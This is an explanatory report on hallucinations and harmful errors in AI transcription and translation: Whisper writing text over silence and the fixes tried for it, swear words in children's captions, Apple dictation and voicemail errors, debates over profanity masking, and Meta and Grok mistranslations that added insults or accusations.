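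The same paper argues that these remedies are unavailable in practice because companies often run Whisper on general-purpose serving software. One such program, vLLM, has no setting for the silence threshold. This is a fair objection to relying on the threshold, but with any serving software, a company can still run a voice detector before Whisper and check the output against a phrase list afterward.

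### Changes inside the model

In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang and colleagues looked for the parts of the decoder that produce invented text. Each of the decoder's 32 layers has 20 self-attention heads, and each head computes its own weights for how much the earlier text counts towards the next token. The researchers switched off the heads with the same number in all layers at once, one number at a time, and measured the effect on UrbanSound8K. Eight of the 20 numbers contributed to the invented text. Switching off numbers 1, 6 and 11 together cut the rate of invented text from 99.97% to 24.10%, but raised the word error rate on the easier LibriSpeech test from 2.12% to 3.57%.

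The team then switched the three heads back on and retrained only those heads, using 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts. After five passes through the data, the rate of invented text over noise was 15.51% and the word error rate on speech was 2.19%. Inventions longer than five tokens, which are the most likely to mislead a reader, fell from 742 to 91. When the team retrained the whole decoder on the same data, the model wrote almost nothing over noise (0.01%), but its word error rate on speech was 100%.

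The "three heads" are three in each layer of the decoder, or 96 of its 640 heads. Heads with the same number in different layers have no special connection, so a search that treated all 640 separately might find a smaller set.

Aparin and colleagues leave the weights alone and alter the encoder's output while Whisper is running. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector of activity as a much longer list of features, of which only 50 are active at once. The method has four steps:

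1. Run Whisper on non-speech clips and record which ones get past its filter.
2. Train a simple classifier to predict those clips from the features.
3. Pick the few features with the most influence on the prediction (25 for Whisper small, 10 for large-v3).
4. During transcription, push those features in the direction that makes an invention less likely, convert the list back into an ordinary vector and let Whisper carry on.

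If z is the list of features, the push is

$$z' = z + \alpha \, s \odot \bar{z}$$

Here s is −1 for features that make inventions more likely, +1 for features that make them less likely and 0 for the rest. The vector z̄ holds each feature's average activity, so each feature is pushed in proportion to that average. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and α sets the strength of the push.

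Across all the non-speech test clips, steering cut the hallucination rate of large-v3 from 86.88% to 27.33%. Whisper small improved even more, with a drop from 72.63% to 14.11%. English transcription got somewhat worse, and Chinese became unusable. On one Chinese test, the character error rate rose from 22.0% to 79.0% for Whisper small and from 9.3% to 59.9% for large-v3. The autoencoder was probably never trained on Chinese speech, so rewriting the vectors with it does damage even without steering. The 27.33% for large-v3 comes from steering two layers. Steering only the last one gives almost the same rate, 29.03%, and harms English much less (a word error rate of 2.38% instead of 3.70% on the easier test).

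Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala work on the decoder instead. They collected its activity on non-speech clips that led to invented text and on clips that Whisper correctly left empty, and subtracted one from the other in pairs. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, then finds the few directions in which the two groups differ most. For large-v3 they kept four. During transcription, the program removes whatever part of the activity h lies along those directions, which form the rows of a matrix B:

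$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \, (h B^{\top}) B$$

In two dimensions, projecting the direction (1, 0) out of h = (3, 4) with α = 1 gives (0, 4). The projection works mainly by raising Whisper's no-speech probability, so the usual threshold of 0.6 filters out more clips.

Applying the projection to every clip nearly eliminates invented text (0.85% on average for large-v3) but makes Whisper discard more than 10% of the real speech clips. The gated version first runs Whisper normally and applies the projection only if the no-speech probability is at least 0.05. It loses 2.86% of the clips in the easier LibriSpeech test and 1.40% in the harder one. With the medium-sized model, it loses almost 10% in the harder test. The researchers suggest flagging doubtful clips for review instead of deleting them, which would reduce the loss where someone has time to listen.

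### Teaching silence without deleting speech

A recogniser that never writes anything would score perfectly on all these non-speech tests. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* therefore adds a second test, with 6,267 clips in which a synthetic voice speaks one of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. A Malay version of Whisper, which its developers had trained with plenty of non-speech audio, wrote words for only 9.3% of clips of non-speech sounds, the lowest rate in the comparison. But it recovered just 41.1% of the spoken phrases, compared with 68.0% for the Whisper version it was built on, and returned nothing for 58% of clips with repeated words.

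The proposed remedy is to train on noise with an empty transcript and on the same stock phrases spoken aloud with a correct one. The experiment retrained large-v3 in 33 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the training data included 22,845 spoken phrases. With the phrases included, the model invented less text on real recordings without speech in 31 pairs and recovered spoken phrases better in 32. In the best run, it wrote words over one of the 42 clips of room tone instead of 26, and recovery rose from 69.8% to 82.7%. It still wrote words 47.8% of the time on the real recordings without speech. The author picked that run by its scores on the benchmark, so its figures are probably a little too favorable.

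Every one of the retrained models got worse on average across 58 languages, while English accuracy hardly changed in most of them. *Calm-Whisper* also trains on noise alone, but it checks for damage only in English audiobooks, so its tests would not show a similar loss in other languages. The two papers also differ on which parts of the model need retraining. In the 58-language study, retraining only attention layers never brought the rate on real recordings below 76% when the spoken phrases were included, and the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, had to change too. *Calm-Whisper* reached 15.51% by retraining attention heads alone, but it used different clips and more passes through its data, and nobody has tested both methods side by side.

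The table shows the results for large-v3. The word error rates are for the easier LibriSpeech test.

| Remedy | Study | Non-speech clips with text | Word error rate | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice activity detection | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 47.2% → 5.2% | 4.06% → 2.67% | A second program |
| Silence threshold of 0.5 | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 47.2% → 46.0% | 4.06% → 4.15% | 0.08% of speech clips lost |
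| Gated projection | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 47.2% → 4.1% | 4.06% → 6.17% | 2.86% of speech clips lost |
| Three retrained head numbers | Wang and colleagues | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% | Other languages untested |
| Sparse autoencoder, two layers | Aparin and colleagues | 86.88% → 27.33% | 2.11% → 3.70% | Chinese unusable |
| Noise plus spoken phrases | *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* | 99.9% → 47.8% | 3.5% → 4.1% | Worse in other languages |

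On these figures, voice activity detection, the oldest and simplest remedy, offers the best trade-off. Gated projection does about one percentage point better on noise but worse on every measure of real speech. Part of voice activity detection's advantage in word error rate may come from other differences between WhisperX and OpenAI's program, since plain large-v3 scores about 2.1% on the same test in two of the other studies. Voice activity detection cannot help with text that Whisper invents while somebody is speaking, and all the tests in the table use clips with no speech.

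Developers who train new speech recognisers on Whisper's transcripts can also filter the hallucinations out of the training data. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* argues that this leaves the new model with no examples of silence paired with an empty transcript, so it too writes text over silence. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not test such a model. Wang and colleagues cite a contrary finding that Distil-Whisper, a smaller model trained on filtered Whisper transcripts, hallucinated less than Whisper on long recordings.

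### Speech and noise look different inside the network

Whisper's decoder activity contains enough information to distinguish speech from noise, even when the model confidently writes text for both. Glazer and colleagues took 400 clips with speech and 400 without, focusing on noise that Whisper had turned into coherent words. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the decoder's activity at the last token to tell the two groups apart. Using any layer from the 10th to the 28th, the probe classified every test clip correctly.

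The perfect score probably overstates how easy the problem is. The speech came largely from collections of read-aloud sentences, which sound nothing like a recording of traffic. The decoder has also written its text by the last token, so the probe may partly detect the difference between a full sentence and a stray "so". Predicting which noise clips will get past Whisper's filter is harder. Aparin and colleagues' classifiers, trained on the encoder's features, scored 0.80 for large-v3, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

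Glazer and colleagues also studied a different failure, in which Whisper repeats a word or phrase over and over. They collected 102 recordings that tended to set off such loops and intervened in one part of the decoder at a time. Changing the self-attention heads made no difference. The loops depended on cross-attention, which connects the decoder to the audio, and intervening in a single cross-attention head in layer 18 suppressed 78.1% of them. Changing self-attention heads did affect the text Whisper invented over noise, so no single intervention is likely to fix both failures.

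### Recognisers with a symbol for "nothing here"

The design of some recognisers makes silence easier to represent. A CTC (connectionist temporal classification) model divides the audio into short frames, 40 milliseconds each in the models below, and labels each frame with a piece of a word or a blank. The program then merges repeated labels and deletes the blanks. Blanks are common even in ordinary speech, and an empty transcript is a long run of them. An RNN-T (recurrent neural network transducer) model also uses blanks but adds a small network that keeps track of the text so far.

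Wang and colleagues ran a CTC model from Nvidia on UrbanSound8K, and it produced text for 13.52% of the clips, compared with 99.97% for Whisper. Without any fix, it did slightly better than *Calm-Whisper*. The CTC design may explain this, but so may the training data. Nvidia trained the model mainly on established speech collections such as audiobooks, phone calls and parliamentary debates, which are unlikely to contain subtitle credits over silence. A fair test would require training both designs on the same data.

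Sayed and colleagues partly disabled two recognisers, the same CTC model and an RNN-T model, and neither invented any fluent text. This does not show that these designs cannot invent sentences, because the damage was artificial, all the recordings contained speech, and the team did not test a Whisper-style model in the same way.

Their results also allow a rough estimate of how often the undamaged models invent text. On 10,058 recordings of accented or degraded speech, an automatic check flagged transcripts that shared no four-word sequence with the correct text. A language model then judged the flagged transcripts and found one fluent invention among 185 from the CTC model and eight among 116 from the RNN-T model. It found two more in a sample of 700 RNN-T transcripts that had passed the check, which scales up to about 28 in the full set. The RNN-T total is therefore roughly 36 inventions,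 or 0.4% of recordings, but it could be off by a factor of three because most of it is extrapolated from two examples.

The RNN-T model's higher count is consistent with the idea that a memory of earlier text makes it easier to invent fluent text, but the two models were also trained on different data. A blank label does not protect a recogniser once people are talking. Nvidia's Parakeet models use CTC or transducer designs, yet Parakeet did worse than Whisper large-v3 on the earnings calls.

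## Swear words in children's captions and an insult in a voicemail

Children's videos are difficult material for a speech recogniser. They are full of music, singing, baby talk and small children's voices, and the people in them keep mentioning ducks, crabs and crafts. Ramesh and colleagues made the first systematic study of how commercial recognisers cope with them. They collected 7,013 English-language videos from popular YouTube Kids channels. For each video they took YouTube's automatic captions, which come from Google's recogniser, and a second transcript from Amazon's. (The paper also gives the number of videos as 7,103, but the rows of its table add up to 7,013. The text counts 24 channels and the table lists 23.)

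### Counting taboo words

To search the transcripts for words unfit for children, the team combined a public list of more than 1,300 offensive words with 76 taboo words that researchers had heard children aged one to ten use. Both lists contain words that are common in children's entertainment, so the team checked them against the subtitles of 57 Disney and Pixar films rated G (suitable for all ages) and removed any word that occurred five or more times. The removed words included "dog", "chicken", "stupid" and "fairy". The words "fuck", "shit" and "rape" never occurred in the films. The team also deleted the names of nationalities and religions by hand, which left 1,301 words.

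In the children's captions, at least one word from this lexicon appears in 39% of the Google transcripts and 52% of the Amazon ones. These counts include words that somebody really said in a harmless sense. The lexicon lists "ho" as an insult, for instance, so the counts include Santa Claus's "ho ho ho". The team therefore picked out 16 unambiguously inappropriate words and counted those separately.

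| Channel | Videos | Any lexicon word: Google | Any lexicon word: Amazon | The 16 worst words: Google | The 16 worst words: Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sesame Street | 2,405 | 432 | 763 | 2 | 122 |
| Ryan's World | 1,437 | 892 | 1,138 | 9 | 383 |
| Moonbug Kids | 632 | 497 | 499 | 31 | 63 |
| All channels | 7,013 | 2,768 | 3,672 | 57 | 813 |

For Sesame Street, the shorter list reduces the number of suspect transcripts from 763 to 122 (5% of the videos) for Amazon and from 432 to two for Google. The paper is slightly unclear about whether the counts for the 16 words are of transcripts or single occurrences. It reports that nearly one in ten videos have at least one of these words in either transcript.

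In 2020, YouTube began replacing suspected swear words in automatic captions with a blank, which may have kept the team from counting some of Google's errors. Google's much lower numbers therefore do not prove that its recogniser is better.

To check whether matches on the short list were words someone had really said, two annotators listened to 100 randomly chosen passages containing "shit", "fuck", "crap", "rape" or "ass". Nobody had said any of the words, which suggests that probably fewer than 3% of all such passages contain a word that was really spoken.

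Amazon's service also gives each word a confidence score, and many of the taboo words had high scores. A captioner who reviewed only the low-confidence words would miss those.

The swear words might be just one kind of error in transcripts that were bad throughout. To check this, the team calculated what share of the distinct words in each pair of transcripts appeared equally often in both. That share was above half for only 42% of the videos. The measure is strict, but many of these captions clearly had other problems too. The team also released 652 audio clips as test material (368 with Amazon errors and 284 with YouTube errors), chosen from passages where the two services largely agreed on the surrounding words. Readers are most likely to believe errors in such passages. Because the team selected the clips, they can't be used to estimate how often such errors happen.

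Nobody knows how many children read these captions. YouTube disables most English subtitles in its Kids app, but the same videos have subtitles on the main site, where many children watch.

### How "crab" becomes "crap"

"Crab" and "crap" differ only in the final consonant, which speakers often swallow. Under a layer of music, the sound may fit both words equally well, and the language prior then decides, as it did between "rice" and "lice". Suppose, purely for illustration, that "crap" is four times as common as "crab" in the training text. Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the ratio of the fits to the sound:

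$$\frac{P(\text{crap})}{P(\text{crab})} = \frac{4}{1} \times \frac{1}{1} = 4$$

At odds of four to one in favor of "crap", a model that picks words in proportion to their probability writes it 80% of the time. A program that always picks the most likely word writes it every time. If the program reports that 80% as its confidence, the score looks reassuring even though the sound had no effect on the choice.

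Slightly better audio isn't enough to fix this. If the sound favours "crab" by three to one, the odds are still 4 to 3 in favour of "crap", which gives it a probability of 57%. The model picks "crab" only if the sound favours it by more than four to one.

The other way to change the odds is through the text. Suppose the four-to-one ratio came from 400 uses of "crap" and 100 of "crab" in general writing. Adding children's books with 900 uses of "crab" and none of "crap" changes the ratio to 400 to 1,000, which lowers the probability of "crap" to 29%. Context can also lower it without new training. After a mention of lobsters and starfish, "crab" might be 20 times as likely as "crap", which puts the probability of "crap" below 5%.

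Some speech software lets its users bias recognition deliberately. Apple's documentation for app developers explains how to favour a supplied list of words or add a custom vocabulary. A captioning service for children's channels could supply the names of animals, toys and craft materials. The recogniser would then need very clear audio to transcribe "crap" correctly when a speaker really does say it.

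### Repairing captions with a language model

Ramesh and colleagues tried using context to correct captions that already contained a swear word. They removed the word and listed words with a similar spelling or sound. Then they had a masked language model such as BERT, which predicts missing words, choose from the list. In "I love to eat [gap] and lobster for dinner", the candidates might be "crab", "crap" and "craft".

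Megatron, the best of five models, restored the right word in 25% of the Amazon errors and 28% of the YouTube errors when candidate words were chosen by spelling. Choosing candidates by sound worked much less well, restoring about 11% for both services. This is surprising because the errors presumably came from how the words sounded.

Even the 25% and 28% overstate the share of errors the model can repair, because the team tested only errors that a single word could fix and whose correct word was in the model's vocabulary. The published percentages are consistent with 53 repairs out of 209 Amazon clips and 48 out of 170 YouTube clips. That would make 101 repairs, or 15% of the 652 clips released.

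Successful corrections include "rape" to "brave" and "bitch" to "beach", in sentences with enough context to show which word was meant. In one failure, the speaker was showing a bed for a character called Venus, the caption read "penis", and the model changed it to "pets". In other failures, the model chose the swear word. Megatron's first choice was a taboo word in 15% of the Amazon cases and 17% of the YouTube ones, probably because its training text was also written mostly for adults. A newer language model would probably do better, but the unfinished sentences common in these videos give any model little context.

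A person could use the same method with more success, because the right word was among Megatron's top five suggestions about 40% of the time. Ramesh and colleagues point out that the picture might also help, since a video that mentions a crab often shows one.

### The garage's voicemail

In early 2025, a Land Rover garage in Motherwell left a voicemail for Louise Littlejohn, a 66-year-old customer from Dunfermline, inviting her to an event. Her iPhone transcribed the message as asking whether she had "been able to have sex" and calling her a "piece of ****", according to BBC News' *Grandmother gets X-rated message after Apple AI fail*. BBC reporters listened to the recording and confirmed it was an ordinary business call.

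The transcript is so garbled that most of it is hard to match to the recording. The BBC suggests that "sex" came from the "sixth" of March, the first day of the event. The insult may have come from "feel free to". The caller told the recipient to "feel free to give me a call" if she was interested, and Apple's text has "you piece of ****" just before "give me a call". If the recogniser turned "feel free to" into "you piece of", its language prior probably supplied the last word, because very few words commonly follow that phrase.

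Peter Bell, who teaches speech technology at Edinburgh University, listened to the recording and thought it would be hard for any speech recogniser to transcribe, because it came over a phone line with background noise and the caller seemed to be reading from a script. The caller's Scottish accent may have contributed, but Bell said such accents no longer cause trouble when the audio is good. "The bigger question is why it outputs that kind of content," he said. He would have expected a product for the public to have safeguards against it. Apple declined to comment.

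Littlejohn thought the message was funny and did not blame the garage. Other people may be less forgiving. *Lost in Transcription* (Kadoma, Shrivastava and Naaman, 2026) describes an experiment in which 207 Americans each watched two one-minute clips of talks, one with accurate subtitles and one with errors made by Google Meet. The researchers used AI-generated voices to give the same speakers either an American or an Indian accent. Whichever accent viewers heard, their ratings of the speaker fell from about 3.9 to about 3.5 on a five-point scale when the subtitles were faulty. The errors were general mistakes rather than insults, and viewers could hear what the speaker had really said, whereas someone who only reads a voicemail has less reason to suspect the software.

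### "Trump" for "racist"

Another Apple speech error emerged at around the same time. In late February 2025, iPhone owners posted videos in which they dictated the word "racist" and "Trump" briefly appeared before the correct word replaced it. Apple promised a fix at once. According to the Associated Press' *Apple to fix iPhone dictation glitch* (2025), the company told reporters that its recogniser can briefly show words with "some phonetic overlap", and that other words containing an "r" triggered the same bug. The news agency could not reproduce the bug a day after it emerged.

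"Racist" and "Trump" share little besides an "r", so this explanation is hard to believe if the software had processed the whole word. It is more plausible if the user was still speaking, because dictation software displays a provisional guess and revises it as more sound arrives. At the very start of "racist", the recogniser has received little more than the "r", so its guess depends mostly on how likely each word was beforehand. A provisional guess would explain why the wrong word disappeared so quickly, but not why it was "Trump", when so many common words actually begin with "r".

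John Burkey, who used to work on Apple's Siri team, suspected that a colleague had done it as a joke. "This smells like a serious prank," he told the *New York Times*, whose reporters had reproduced the error. He reasoned that the self-correction pointed to a change in the code or the data, according to Sherrer (2025) in *Apple Blames AI Glitch After Dictation Replaces the Word ‘Racist’ With ‘Trump’*. But dictation software routinely corrects its provisional text, so the correction is weak evidence of a prank. Sherrer also notes that the error seemed to start after an update to Apple's servers, which fits a prank and a botched update equally well.

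9to5Mac, an Apple news site, found that "rampage" also triggered the bug. This favours the company, since a prankster targeting "racist" would have had no obvious reason to include "rampage", though the site said it was choosing to believe in the prank anyway. AppleInsider proposed that years of news had put "racist" and "Trump" close together in the training text. That could make one word more likely to follow the other, but it is less clear why it would make one replace the other when someone says a single word.

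Apple's explanation is incomplete, and the prank theory is based on a hunch from one former employee, Burkey. If he is right, somebody planted the word, and the tool did not add it on its own.

### Blocking the words

A list of forbidden words is the simplest safeguard of the kind Bell had in mind. YouTube's automatic captions show "[ __ ]" in place of any word that the software flags as potentially inappropriate. This has been the default since 2020. According to YouTube's *Use automatic captioning*, the purpose is to prevent such words from "mistakenly appearing". The filter applies to automatic captions and their automatic translations, but not to captions that a person has edited.

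Masking swear words is reasonable on a children's channel. If the 100 passages that Ramesh and colleagues checked are typical, nearly every swear word in the captions is an error, so the mask hides almost nothing that anyone said, although the child still sees a gap where "crab" should be. Masking is harder to justify on a comedian's channel. If the captions contain 200 swear words and the comedian said 190 of them, the mask deletes 190 correct words to hide ten mistakes.

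Masking swear words in captions disadvantages people who cannot check the audio for what was removed. Khalifa (2020), in *Why you should never censor audible profanity in captions/subtitles?*, writes as someone who depends on captions and calls masking by default condescending. Hearing viewers get the word, so in his view deaf viewers should get it too. He adds that the software also masks harmless words it misidentifies as swearing, and that readers cannot tell which kind is missing. One of his readers, who has an auditory processing disorder, described having to ask a relative what a speaker had said because the meaning of the sentence depended on the swear word.

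American television has to follow Khalifa's principle. The FCC, the federal regulator, requires captions to match the spoken words, including any slang a programme uses deliberately. The same standard matters for transcripts kept as records, because a masked word may be the evidence if an employee complains about abuse in a recorded meeting.

A tool can also replace the word instead of masking it, which is worse for the record because it leaves no trace. Eric Bailey, an accessibility writer, tested how a range of products transcribed seven well-known swear words for his site, ericwbailey.website. The dictation program Dragon Home wrote "shipped" for "shit" and "flock" for "fuck". In the "crab" example, blocking "crap" would shift its probability to the remaining candidates. The children's caption would probably come out right, but a speaker who did say "crap" would appear to have said "crab".

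Blocking also misses much of the harm. Littlejohn's message is still an insult in the BBC's version, which stars out the last word. No list of swear words would include "Trump". The lists also catch words they shouldn't. A user complained on Microsoft Learn, the company's help site, that captions in the meeting software Teams were blocking technical terms.

Services differ in which words they mask. In Bailey's test, done before spring 2023, Skype masked all seven words, Google Meet and Teams masked five, and Zoom, Slack and TikTok masked none. Teams misheard the other two, turning one into "Titz", a town in Germany. Microsoft later let Teams users turn the filter off, as described in its *Profanity filtering control for live captions in Teams meetings*, but kept it on by default.

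In April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that the Teams profanity filter would be turned off for anyone who had never set a preference, citing accessibility and European Union requirements. The change was rolling out in June, and Microsoft revised the timetable in a notice updated in July. Teams users can turn the filter back on for themselves. YouTube still masks swear words by default, and only the uploader can change the setting, so a deaf viewer cannot turn the masking off.

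## Facebook and Instagram translations that added insults and accusations

People who need a translation usually can't check it against the original, so an added insult or threat looks like the author's own words. Most of the well-documented public cases come from Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both and was called Facebook until 2021, translates posts and profiles there with its own software.

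### A morning greeting that led to an arrest

On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photo on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer in Beitar Illit, an Israeli settlement in the West Bank, with a coffee and a cigarette. The caption was one Arabic word, يصبحهم, a colloquial way of wishing people good morning. Facebook translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to Haaretz's *Israel Arrests Palestinian Because Facebook Translated 'Good Morning' to 'Attack Them'* (2017).

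Attackers had used bulldozers before, so the photo seemed to the Israeli police to confirm the translation. They arrested the man "on suspicion of incitement", a police spokeswoman told Magid (2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post*). No Arabic-speaking officer had read the caption. The police realised their mistake while questioning him and let him go after a few hours. He deleted the post and declined to talk to reporters.

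Facebook apologised to the man and his family but did not explain what caused the mistranslation. It said only that its translation systems "made an error" and that such mistakes "might happen from time to time", in a statement printed in Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates ‘Good Morning’ as ‘Attack Them’*. IBTimes UK's *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post* (2017) notes that Facebook had announced a move to neural translation that August. The new system may have been responsible, but the timing alone is weak evidence.

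Readers of the linguistics blog Language Log tried to work out the cause in the comments on *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017). Arabic normally leaves out short vowels, so the caption consists of the letters y-ṣ-b-ḥ-h-m. The readers had three main theories:

- The tool read ṣ as dh, which gives a word for "he slaughters them". But then the output should have been "slaughter", not the milder "hurt".
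- The tool dropped the ḥ, which gives a word that can mean "hurt them".
- The tool used a rare dictionary sense of the verb, "to attack in the morning". The reader who found this sense had never heard of it, and compared the choice to taking "Can you draw them?" as a question about disembowelling people.

The dropped-letter theory fits the output best. If so, the error is a substitution like "crap" for "crab", but caused by similar spelling instead of similar sound. One reader suspected that the greeting was too colloquial to appear in the texts the software had learned from, which would make any of the three errors more likely. Another found that Google's translator rendered it as "Become them", so Facebook's tool was not the only one that mistranslated the word. Under any of these theories, the translation added the harm, because the greeting contained no threat.

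### Xi Jinping's name in Burmese

China's leader, Xi Jinping, visited Myanmar in January 2020, and a statement in Burmese about the visit appeared on the official Facebook page of Aung San Suu Kyi, who then led the country's civilian government. Facebook's English translation repeatedly called Xi "Mr Shithole". A headline from the Irrawaddy, a local news journal, became "Dinner honors president shithole".

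This time Facebook gave a cause. According to the Taipei Times, the company said its system did not have Xi's name in its Burmese database and had guessed. The company also tested similar Burmese words beginning with "xi" or "shi", and they produced the same obscenity. A prank is unlikely because other words triggered the same error, as "rampage" did in Apple's dictation bug.

The linguist Julian Wheatley looked at the Burmese text for Language Log's *President Shithole* (2020). In Burmese the name sounds roughly like "shi kyin phyin", which is very similar to "chi kyin phyin", a phrase that combines words for excrement and the anus. Wheatley suggested that the software didn't have the name in its inventory and used the closest phrase that made some sense, though he found this explanation "a bit far-fetched".

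The missing name explains why the tool had to guess, but not why it produced a common word. A human translator who doesn't recognise a name spells it out in the other alphabet. If the tool had done the same, it would have produced an odd spelling of "Xi Jinping" instead of an insult.

Global Voices (2020) reports that Facebook took more than 24 hours to correct the error and switched off Burmese-to-English translation. The company apologised for the offence. It also had a commercial reason to worry, because China was its largest source of revenue after the United States, even though mainland China blocks the site. Few readers can have believed that Aung San Suu Kyi's office had called its guest a shithole, so the harm was probably limited to embarrassment and the loss of the translation service.

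An earlier failure of the same service was more serious. In 2018, Facebook temporarily removed Burmese translation after Reuters published examples of its output. One post had advocated killing Muslims, but the English version read "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". The post was part of a wave of hatred against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, some 730,000 of whom had fled a military crackdown. In this case the translation removed harmful content, so anyone who relied on the English to look for incitement would have missed a call for murder.

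### "Terrorists" in an Instagram profile

In October 2023, during the war between Israel and Hamas, an Instagram user heard from a Palestinian friend that the app was mistranslating profiles. The user, who wasn't Palestinian, tested this by changing his own bio to include the English word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag emoji and the Arabic phrase *alhamdulillah*, "praise be to God". He pressed "See translation" and filmed the result. The table lists the outputs that 404 Media reported in *Instagram ‘Sincerely Apologizes’ For Inserting ‘Terrorist’ Into Palestinian Bio Translations*.

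| Text in the bio | Instagram's English version |
|---|---|
| "Palestinian", flag, Arabic phrase | "Praise be to god, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom" |
| Arabic phrase alone | "Thank God" |
| The full bio again, after he had publicised the error | "Palestinian terrorists [flag] Praise be to Allah" |

The first two rows work as a small controlled test because both contain the same Arabic phrase. It was translated correctly on its own, so the phrase alone did not cause the accusation. The trigger must have involved the word "Palestinian", the flag or both, but the user removed them together, so his test cannot show which. Two more attempts, one without the flag and one without the word, would have separated them. A bio with "Jordanian" and a Jordanian flag would have been even more informative. If that had been translated correctly, the fault would have been in how the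 system handled Palestinians, not in how it handled any mixture of English, Arabic and emoji.

The third row counts against the idea that the system had memorised one sentence, because "terrorists" was still there even though the claim about fighting for freedom had disappeared and the word order had changed. It is also odd that the tool altered this part of the bio, because "Palestinian" was already in English. Only the Arabic needed translating, and the tool translated it correctly every time.

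Nothing in the bio corresponds to "terrorists", so this is a clear case of added harm rather than mistranslation. The user said the error had been up for at least three hours, according to the BBC's *Instagram sorry for adding 'terrorist' to some Palestinian user bios*. Meta apologised for a problem that "briefly caused inappropriate Arabic translations" and said it had fixed it.

The company published no cause for the error. Six days after 404 Media first asked, it still had not said which translation model Instagram was using. Some users suspected a disgruntled employee or government interference. In *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box*, 404 Media asked about the cause. It interviewed Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, who had recently published a paper on the weaknesses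 of multilingual language models.

Their hypothesis is that the model learned to associate Palestinians with terrorism from its training text. Nicholas thought it must have, because it would not "pull that association out of thin air". Multilingual models learn mainly from English, and much of that English comes from the internet, where people have linked Palestinians with terrorism for years. Because the model processes all the words together, Arabic script next to the word "Palestinian" could trigger the association, even though neither would do so alone. Bhatia added that training text in Arabic dialects is scarce, so the few examples that mention Palestinians have a large influence.

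This fits the user's test well. A strong language prior would also produce this when the source is three short fragments that don't form a sentence. But the test would have come out the same way if somebody had tampered with the system, and Nicholas and Bhatia said that nobody outside Meta could be certain. They didn't know whether the bias, if that was the cause, came from the English data, the Arabic data or somewhere else. The source of the bias matters for the repair, since adding Arabic text would do little about an association learned from English. Bhatia's first request was for companies to disclose which models they use and what data they train them on.

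None of these reports describes an arrest or an attack that followed from the 2023 error. But the accusation appeared in people's own descriptions of themselves during a war, and the platform's owner had known since 2017 that police might act on a bad translation.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, Siddaramaiah, the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted in Kannada that he had paid his respects to the actress B. Saroja Devi, who had just died. Meta's English version began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday", as Orie reports in *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister’s death*. In Kannada, a description such as "who died yesterday" comes before the noun it describes, and the tool seems to have attached it to the minister's name, which came just before it.

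That is an ordinary grammatical mistake, and the source did report a death, but not Siddaramaiah's. The mistake still counts as added harm because a false report that the head of a state government is dead could cause disorder. The rest of the translation was so garbled that many readers would have doubted it. Meta apologised and said it had fixed the problem. A day later, the translation of the same post described the dead actress as paying "his last respects", which is wrong but harmless.

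Siddaramaiah's office had asked Meta to suspend Kannada translation until it became more reliable. He also complained that Facebook often shows the translation by default and that authors cannot turn it off for their readers, according to NDTV's *Meta Apologises After Facebook's Auto-Translation Declared Siddaramaiah Dead*.

The social network X has had the same problem. It has replaced Google Translate with its own AI model, Grok, as its main tool for translating posts, Social Media Today reports. In January 2026, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, posted in Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, to thank the country's president for his Republic Day greetings. Deccan Chronicle's *Grok AI Mistranslation of PM Modi’s Maldives Post Sparks Online Row* describes the original as a standard diplomatic message. Grok's translation mentioned "anti-India campaigns", a phrase with no basis in the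 post, according to Singh (2026).

As in the Instagram case, the translation added harmful content, turning a polite note into an accusation against another country. NDTV notes that relations between India and the Maldives had recently been tense. The model may well have learned from news about that tension to associate mentions of both countries with quarrels, but this is only a guess.

A better-known case from February 2025 involved a disputed place name, not an insult or accusation. NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, used Google's translation software to subtitle live streams of its international news. During a report on 10 February, some of the Chinese subtitles called the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, the Diaoyu Islands. That is their usual name in Chinese, but a Japanese public broadcaster could not accept it. NHK ended the service that day, according to the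 news agency Jiji Press in *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025). Meta, by contrast, kept translating Kannada after its software announced a living man's death.

Readers may soon see more translations without asking for them. In December 2026, Threads, another Meta platform, began testing automatic translation of Chinese, Japanese and Korean posts for users in the United States. *Threads tests automatic post translations* (Hutchinson, 2026) explains that these users previously had to tap "translate", and that some are already worried about errors. Users who tap the button at least know that the words come from a machine.

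### Why incident reports cannot give a rate

These incidents show that translation tools can add threats, obscenities and accusations to harmless text. As a result, a construction worker was detained for several hours, and Instagram users who called themselves Palestinian appeared to call themselves terrorists.

The reports do not show how often this happens, because none of them gives the number of translations the tool produced over the same period. A handful of public cases in nine years is compatible with one harmful addition in ten thousand translations or one in a hundred million. An addition becomes public only if someone who can read both languages sees both texts and a journalist finds the result interesting. Cases involving presidents and prime ministers easily meet these conditions, but the construction worker's greeting became public only because the police arrested him.

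A Language Log reader described an error that never made the news. Facebook translated a standard Hebrew holiday greeting as "Merry Christmas" from Hanukkah until at least Passover, and users who noticed had no effective way to complain. If a conspicuous mistake in a common phrase can last for months, rarer and nastier ones in private posts could easily go unrecorded.

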